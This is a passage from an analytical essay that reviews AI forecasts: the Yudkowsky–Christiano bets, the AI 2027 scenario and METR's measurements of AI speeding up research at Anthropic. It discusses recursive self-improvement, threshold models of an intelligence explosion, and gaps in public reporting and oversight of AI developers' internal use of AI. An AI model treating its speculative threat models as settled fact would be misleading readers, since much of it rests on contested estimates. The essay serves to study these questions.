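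Revenue is still far from the trillions. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, up from about $6.4 billion a year earlier. If their combined revenue kept growing that fast, it would pass $1 trillion early in 2028. But The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months before.

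Yudkowsky nearly ruled out trillions of dollars in both AI investment and AI revenue. That hasn't fully happened, but events have moved a long way towards it. He qualified his prediction the next day, saying that a trillion dollars could go into what looks like AI research while a strange prototype "off to one side" ends the world. If that is possible, the spending can't refute his view of how the world ends. It does count against his reason for expecting little spending, which was that regulators would leave AI few ways to make money. He had named coding tools and romantic chatbots as relatively unregulated exceptions, and coding turned out to be a very large one.

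The speed of the boom also fits Christiano's account. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. The five companies' capital spending has roughly doubled in a year, which is fast but well short of a tenfold jump.

### Where Christiano went wrong

Christiano's boldest forecast was that shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC. He thought Nvidia charged about ten times what its chips cost to make, and that competitors such as Google would reduce this markup. He had already lost this bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%.

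He then lost it by a much larger margin. Nvidia's value grew about ninefold, from a little over half a trillion dollars at the time of the exchange to $5 trillion in October 2025, while TSMC's grew about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin also rose, from about 65% to about 75%. This matters for the wider argument because Christiano expects competition to stop any one company from getting far ahead, and Yudkowsky had asked how Nvidia's lead fitted that view. But Yudkowsky said he had no forecast of his own about Nvidia, so he can't claim this as a success.

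Coding tools also grew faster than Christiano expected. He suggested that Codex's revenue might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Even starting from $10 million, four doublings would give only $160 million in 2025. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Code, released that year, was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year, and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Yudkowsky had said that if he bet on a jump in any product's revenue, he would pick one in a relatively unregulated industry, such as Codex. He deserves some credit, but not much, because he also said that five years of stagnation wouldn't have surprised him. Revenue can also jump without a jump in ability, because sales, like all-or-nothing test scores, can rise abruptly while the error rate falls smoothly.

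### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement they could express in numbers, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Christiano had suggested that theorem proving would be a useful early indicator of what large models can do, because testing it doesn't require billions of dollars. Yudkowsky thought he might be more optimistic than Christiano about AI achieving impressive feats that make no money, and asked him what AI shouldn't be able to do within five years. Christiano chose the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that can win a gold medal. His median guess was that in five years programs would solve 10% of the problems on the Olympiad's shortlist, excluding the types that suit computers best.

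Christiano at first put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. After a reader pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8%, Yudkowsky said his own figure was at least 16%. Christiano then looked through recent contests and noticed that solving four of the six problems was sometimes enough for gold. He raised his estimate to 8%, but kept 4% for an AI that could solve the hardest problem of the year.

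Yudkowsky and Christiano settled the terms early in 2022. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest was capable of a gold medal, under the Grand Challenge's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. They staked credibility instead of money. If Yudkowsky won, someone who had trusted both men equally would give his views twice the weight of Christiano's, because he had given the event twice the probability. If Christiano won, his views would get about 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's, because he had given a 92% probability to the event not happening and Yudkowsky had given 84%. Christiano later added that observers could reasonably update less than this, since neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

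In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems working together scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, but took up to three days on some problems. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the human time limits and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold.

Whether this settles the bet depends on how strictly one reads the terms. The Grand Challenge requires computer-checkable proofs from a program made public before the contest. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and neither company had released its model. One reader thought OpenAI's result fell short of the bet's standards but came close to a win for Yudkowsky, while another thought it was enough. Christiano had said he didn't care about the requirement to publish the program. Yudkowsky had also set it aside, limiting his forecast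 to whether the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025, and by that standard he won.

Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. The rule he had written for choosing that problem picks the third problem in 2024 and the sixth in 2025, and the AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved neither.

The bet didn't test a threshold model directly, because a generality threshold doesn't imply that AI will win a gold medal by a particular year. Even if it had, a factor of two is weak evidence, enough to raise a credence of 30% to 46%. Yudkowsky was less surprised than Christiano by fast progress in mathematics, though at 16% he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. The progress looked fairly gradual, with a score just below gold one year and gold the next.

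One bet is also weak evidence of who forecasts better in general. Suppose the two men had made eight bets at these odds and Yudkowsky had won only one. That win would favour him by a factor of two, but each of his seven losses would favour Christiano by a factor of about 1.1, and together the losses would almost cancel out the win. Christiano had wanted a batch of bets for this reason, but the Olympiad was the only clear disagreement they found that would be settled soon.

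### AI 2027's numbers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the years before its threshold, as Christiano had asked Yudkowsky to do. In early 2026 in its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. The speed-up reaches three times in January 2027 and four times in March, when AI becomes better than people at coding. By September, AI does the research itself and the speed-up is 50 times.

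This was faster than most of the team expected. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested thinking of the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so progress a little slower than the scenario would not refute the team's beliefs.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities were changing at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Lifland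 and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative forecasts correct, including the description of AI agents as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was at most two months.

The research speed-up, the quantity closest to the threshold, did worst, at only 17% of the predicted pace. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, the scenario's authors at the AI Futures Project called this grade harsh. They said they had overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario, before a METR study found that AI was slowing programmers down. By late 2025, they thought AI was helping about as much as they had originally believed it was at the start of the year.

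Accurate forecasts of test scores are weak evidence for or against a threshold. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. The median forecasts were close on most tests. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. People who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected this later. The forecasts were less accurate for practical effects. Respondents predicted $16 billion in combined revenue for three AI companies, which reached $30.4 billion.

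The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times since. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

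Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They put this five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, their own forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive on the team. They haven't reached a firm conclusion about why the model was wrong.

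If both of the team's assessments are right, the research speed-up was about a year behind the scenario at the end of 2025 and five months ahead of it eleven months later, so it covered more than two years of the scenario in less than one. Part of this apparent acceleration may come from a change of method. The team based its first assessment on its own estimates of how much AI helped researchers, and its second on METR's estimate of one company's progress.

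Full research automation in 2027 wouldn't by itself confirm a threshold model, because a gradual process could also get there by then. Several of the team's methods extend recent trends without assuming that automation will speed up progress any further, and they still give dates between 2027 and mid-2028. The threshold model's distinctive prediction is that progress will accelerate much more sharply in the months after full automation.

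### What both camps expected to stay normal

In the joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025, the AI 2027 team agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that strong AGI would probably not have arrived by early 2029. The world would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to "independently discover new science". The AI 2027 team agreed "only barely", since Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

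AI exceeded the forecast about discovery within a year. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in his post "The Mathocalypse" that a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years saw a completely new construction in the proof. In November a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved a major conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run. A proof found with AI also settled the Riemann hypothesis that month.

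Individual forecasters made similar mistakes. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits a January forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months, after AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, the forecaster decided that the prediction had failed, although this was less clear on closer inspection.

In their joint forecast, the signatories didn't exclude mathematics from science or require AI to choose its own problems to count as independent. Someone could still defend the forecast on either ground, but a proof that requires a new construction is a discovery in any ordinary sense. The failure is clearest for mathematics and theoretical computer science, because AI may still be much worse at sciences that depend on slow experiments.

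Other parts of the joint statement have held up better. People still do most jobs, and AI has had little effect on productivity. The statement also described AI before strong AGI as a tool that can't work alone for long, which is harder to defend now that public models can complete some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. Its forecasts for specific dates, about benchmarks and flights to Paris, are hard to prove wrong because the signatories only called those outcomes possible or not very surprising. They firmly expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but both camps expected this, so it can't show which camp is right.

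Neither camp's threshold has clearly been reached. The AI Futures Project still expects AI research to be fully automated only in the future, and Narayanan and Kapoor's strong AGI has to succeed in the outside world as well as in a laboratory. AI therefore began making major discoveries before the point at which both camps expected things to stop being normal. They had assumed that AI would gain this ability along with the ability to replace people at most jobs, but it began making discoveries without being able to replace them.

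This failure counts against the simplest threshold model, in which everything stays ordinary until strong AGI and then changes at once. It counts less against the AI 2027 team's qualified version, which allowed AI to stop being normal somewhat earlier. It doesn't clearly favour either camp. The AI 2027 team expected strong AGI sooner, so early discoveries should have surprised them less. But Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that they expect the main bottlenecks to be in getting feedback from the outside world, which a computer doesn't need to check a proof.

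The episode also shows that agreement between opponents proves little. The two camps shared much of their evidence and extended many of the same trends, so they could easily share a mistake. By November 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had largely abandoned the forecast that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029.

### The record so far

The table rates how risky each prediction was in Popper's sense.

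| Prediction | Who made it | How risky it was | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output stays on trend until the end | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Low, since others expected the same for years | Correct so far |
| AI investment and revenue don't reach the trillions before the end | Yudkowsky, 2021 | High | Investment is close to $1 trillion a year; revenue is far lower |
| AI investment grows enormously | Christiano, 2021 | Fairly high, since Yudkowsky nearly ruled it out | Correct |
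| Nvidia falls behind other AI companies | Christiano, 2021 | High, since it was a bet against the market | Wrong by a wide margin |
| Revenue from Codex starts below $10 million and doubles yearly | Christiano, 2021 | Moderate | Much too low for coding tools |
| World output grows 10% in a year before any catastrophe | Christiano, 2021 | High | Not yet tested |
| AI can win Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky, over 16%; Christiano, under 8% | Low, since the estimates differ by a factor of two | AI reached gold level, which slightly favours Yudkowsky |
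| Benchmarks, revenue and computing power rise as in AI 2027 | AI 2027 team, 2025 | Moderate | About 65% of the predicted pace, later 75% |
| AI speeds up algorithmic progress 1.5-fold in early 2026 and threefold by January 2027 | AI 2027 team, 2025 | High | Far behind at first, then ahead on the team's reading of METR's report |
| Less than a 4% chance that AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | AI Futures Project's model, August 2026 | High | Probably wrong, if METR's estimate is right |
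| AI can replace the best AI researchers in 2027 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | High | Not yet tested |
| AI can't independently discover new science in early 2029 | Both camps, 2025 | Low as a test between them | Overtaken in 2026 |
| People still do most jobs in early 2029 | Both camps, 2025 | Low as a test between them | Correct so far |

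## Do measurements inside AI companies show a threshold approaching?

The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts depend heavily on what METR found inside one company, Anthropic. If the threshold is the full automation of AI research, most of the evidence that it is approaching will be inside AI companies, which use their best systems before anyone else can. Four quantities matter most. The share of research that AI does alone shows how far off the threshold is, and the research speed-up shows how much that automation has helped so far. The returns to research effort, r, determine whether progress accelerates or fades once AI does all the research. The generation time limits how abrupt any acceleration can be.

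### Why the share of AI-written code misleads

The best-known figure, the share of code written by AI, measures none of these. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

AI's share of the code is very different from its share of the work. Suppose researchers used to spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI now writes 80% of it instantly. AI has then taken over 24% of the work, and the bottleneck formula limits the speed-up to a factor of 1.3. AI also makes code so easy to produce that people ask for much more of it. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 400 that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, AI writes 80% of the code, but the engineer may be hardly more productive. For this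 reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

Anthropic's figures suggest that much of its AI-written code adds to what people wrote before. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If AI wrote 80% of that, people were still writing 1.6 times as much as before, and if it wrote 90%, they were writing 0.8 times as much. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the code went into long-postponed fixes, including over 800 in April 2026 that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years.

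### Closer measures of automation

A better measure is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures of 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve reaches 99% around April 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Two points are too few to tell which curve is right, and progress could be slower than either if the remaining tasks are harder.

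OpenAI reported that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Li and colleagues point out that this ratio doesn't measure effective research labour or r, and that OpenAI itself says growing computing power affects the figures and human bottlenecks still matter. Running time is a poor measure of labour because a day spent on a hopeless approach counts in full, and a model that finishes a task in half the time counts for half as much.

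We can learn little from counting hours, as an experiment at Anthropic shows. Two researchers spent about a week on the AI safety problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the two models' performance. Claude agents then closed 97% of the gap in a total of 800 hours, around ten times the researchers' working time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

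The size of the eventual break depends on *s*, how much faster AI is than people at the tasks it already does. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude took about two hours to trace a fault that would normally take an engineer two to three days, so *s* was about 10, though an example chosen by the company may not be typical. Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results show rapid improvement, but the test measures how much faster the program runs, not how long the model takes to improve it, so it doesn't give a value for *s*.

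Companies also survey their staff about how much AI increases their output. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey at the company and judged the results weak evidence because the sample was small, the answers were coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

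### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct estimate of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made it. METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

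METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

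METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but thought that causes other than AI had contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

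The pace of progress has nearly doubled before without automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so the latest doubling is measured against the already faster pace.

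A single large jump can also look like a lasting acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's index rose 1.86 times as fast after Claude Opus 4.5 as before it, and 4.28 times as fast if the dividing line is Opus 4.6, the next model in that series. Much of the difference comes from Mythos Preview, which gained about 8 points in two months when the old trend was 15.5 points a year. If the index had then returned to the old trend, progress over the whole year would have been only about 1.35 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

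Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

### How much faster are the researchers?

For AI to double the overall pace of progress, it must make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress comes from training compute and software. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

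Software progress in turn depends on computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold because ideas also get harder to find. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

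Other estimates of how much researchers would have to speed up to double overall progress range from fivefold to about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speedup would be enough. It also quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain the company then observed, or about fortyfold.

Cotra's tenfold estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's measure of automation. In the strict bottleneck model, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do at least 90% of the work if people stay at their old tasks, or 68% if they move to the remaining ones. Anthropic's figure in August was 26%. Most likely, that figure leaves out much of AI's contribution, since people also use AI for tasks they supervise closely. Otherwise, either Cotra's estimate is too high or researchers can work around the tasks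 AI doesn't do more easily than the strict model allows.

AI's contribution also has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because new ideas get harder to find. If a company's research staff grows 2.4-fold a year, its effective research labour has to grow 5.8-fold a year to keep its software improving twice as fast as before. AI therefore has to multiply each researcher's productivity by 2.4 every year, or progress will slow again.

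### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

METR published a second report on 20 November, this time on public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested them on much longer and more open-ended tasks than before in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites a report in MIT Technology Review that some abilities are still improving exponentially. On METR's original plot, time horizons doubled every four months. Chan and colleagues estimate that the recent doubling time is about three months, and they extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do work that takes an expert several months.

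A constant doubling time means steady exponential growth, so the trend doesn't by itself show a threshold approaching. It does count somewhat against a forecast of gradual change in *METR Time Horizons*, which predicted that growth, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable part of companies' computing budgets. METR's November results point to continued exponential growth, but the forecast could still come true by the end of 2027.

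Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, models tried to design new AI evaluations for METR, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this kind of judgement could be the remaining bottleneck when AI does nearly everything else.

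### Is the loop strong enough?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) doubts that better judgement would be enough. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as current data suggest before it could sustain itself. This corresponds to a multiplication factor *k* of 0.1 to 0.2, when it has to reach 1. He argues that companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, and may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. He still expects AI to advance incredibly fast compared with other technologies, and says he could be underestimating it, as other forecasters have.

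Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment weakens that claim, at least for Anthropic, because it used scores from unreleased models that he couldn't see, though a doubled pace is still well short of runaway acceleration.

His estimate of the loop's strength is harder to assess. In the earlier bottleneck example, *k* was only 0.13 when AI did 99% of the work, but jumped to 1.4 when AI did all of it. So the loop could be weak today and still become strong after full automation. But Naam is asking whether even fully autonomous AI research would run away, and in that case *k* equals r. A value of 0.1 to 0.2 would be far below the estimates from paper counts, though close to the lowest that Tadepalli considered.

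Cotra's reasoning gives a much higher *k*. If AI is making software improve 2.5 times as fast and r is 1.4, the formula for steady growth puts *k* at about 0.84. That formula assumes the loop has had time to settle, which it probably hasn't after one year, but the gap between 0.84 and 0.2 shows how poorly anyone can measure the loop so far.

Chan and colleagues thought AI had not reached the threshold in September but was probably nearing it. At this threshold, AI can keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute, so the threshold could come before full automation. METR's later finding fits this judgement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks.

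Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that METR's figures rest largely on tasks whose answers a computer can check, the same kind of tasks developers train models on. Rapid gains on these tasks don't show that the models are improving at the rest of research. Salvaggio cites a study that gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote them to grade the results. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they stuck with approaches that had plainly failed. He also points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment appeared.

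Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that great insights are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving. It asked them what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how each session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. Because the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall.

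Salvaggio's argument is stronger against an early threshold than against a threshold at full automation. If choosing directions and recognising failure originally took 5% of a project's time and AI can't do them at all, research can still run up to 20 times as fast, and there will be a further break when AI learns to do them.

### What each view forbids next

The research-automation, generality and gradual views can all accommodate the data so far, but they rule out different things over the next few years.

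| View | What it expects next | What would count strongly against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research-automation threshold | Research speeds up more steeply as AI takes over the last tasks, then keeps accelerating | AI does 95% of the old work but research is less than twice as fast, or progress slows for two years after full automation |
| Generality threshold, in Byrnes's version | Language models improve but still need people for some essential work | Language models take over all AI research and go on to surpass top experts in every field |
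| Gradual model | The pace settles at two or three times its old level, or falls back | The pace keeps multiplying, for example to four times its old level by late 2027 and eight times by late 2028, without much faster growth in compute |

The figure for the research-automation threshold comes from the bottleneck formula. If AI does 95% of researchers' old work ten times as fast as they did, research should run 6.9 times as fast. If a fifth of a project's original time went on experiments that can't run any faster, the speed-up falls to 3.2 times. A less than twofold speed-up would therefore be hard to explain.

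If automation stalls at 60%, the forecasts of full automation in 2027 will fail, but the mechanism could still be right. Slowing progress after full automation would be stronger evidence against the mechanism because it would suggest that r is below 1.

Byrnes's version of the generality threshold rules out much less. It is consistent with a slump, and with almost any speed-up inside AI companies as long as language models don't become superintelligent. Yudkowsky's looser version doesn't clearly rule out any result of these measurements. It would be easier to test if he attributed models' poor judgement to a single missing ingredient, because designing evaluations, assessing arguments and knowing when to start again should then all improve together.

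The doubling that METR found is compatible with a gradual model, since new training methods seem to have had a similar effect in 2024. A pace that keeps doubling because each improvement in AI speeds up the next would be hard to reconcile with that model. METR's range of plausible values already runs from 1.3 to 3, so a rise from 2 to 2.5 over the next year would be too small to settle the matter, while a rise to 5 would be hard to miss.

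### What outsiders would need to see

Most of these tests need data that only the companies have. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report this data to officials and independent auditors. To estimate r, outsiders would need to know how each company divides its research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. To notice an explosion starting, they would need to know what share of research contributions comes from AI and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Chan and colleagues also want to know how much training runs and experiments delay progress, which would help estimate the generation time. They say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which figures to report.

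Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. The computing figures would help outsiders estimate r, but none of the three measures gives r or the generation time directly. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk assessors have. During METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

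The public figures have also been less informative than the private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

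That difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of overall progress as an early warning if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months later. In Li and colleagues' worked example, that delay is more than a fifth of the time between full automation and the point where the equation breaks down.
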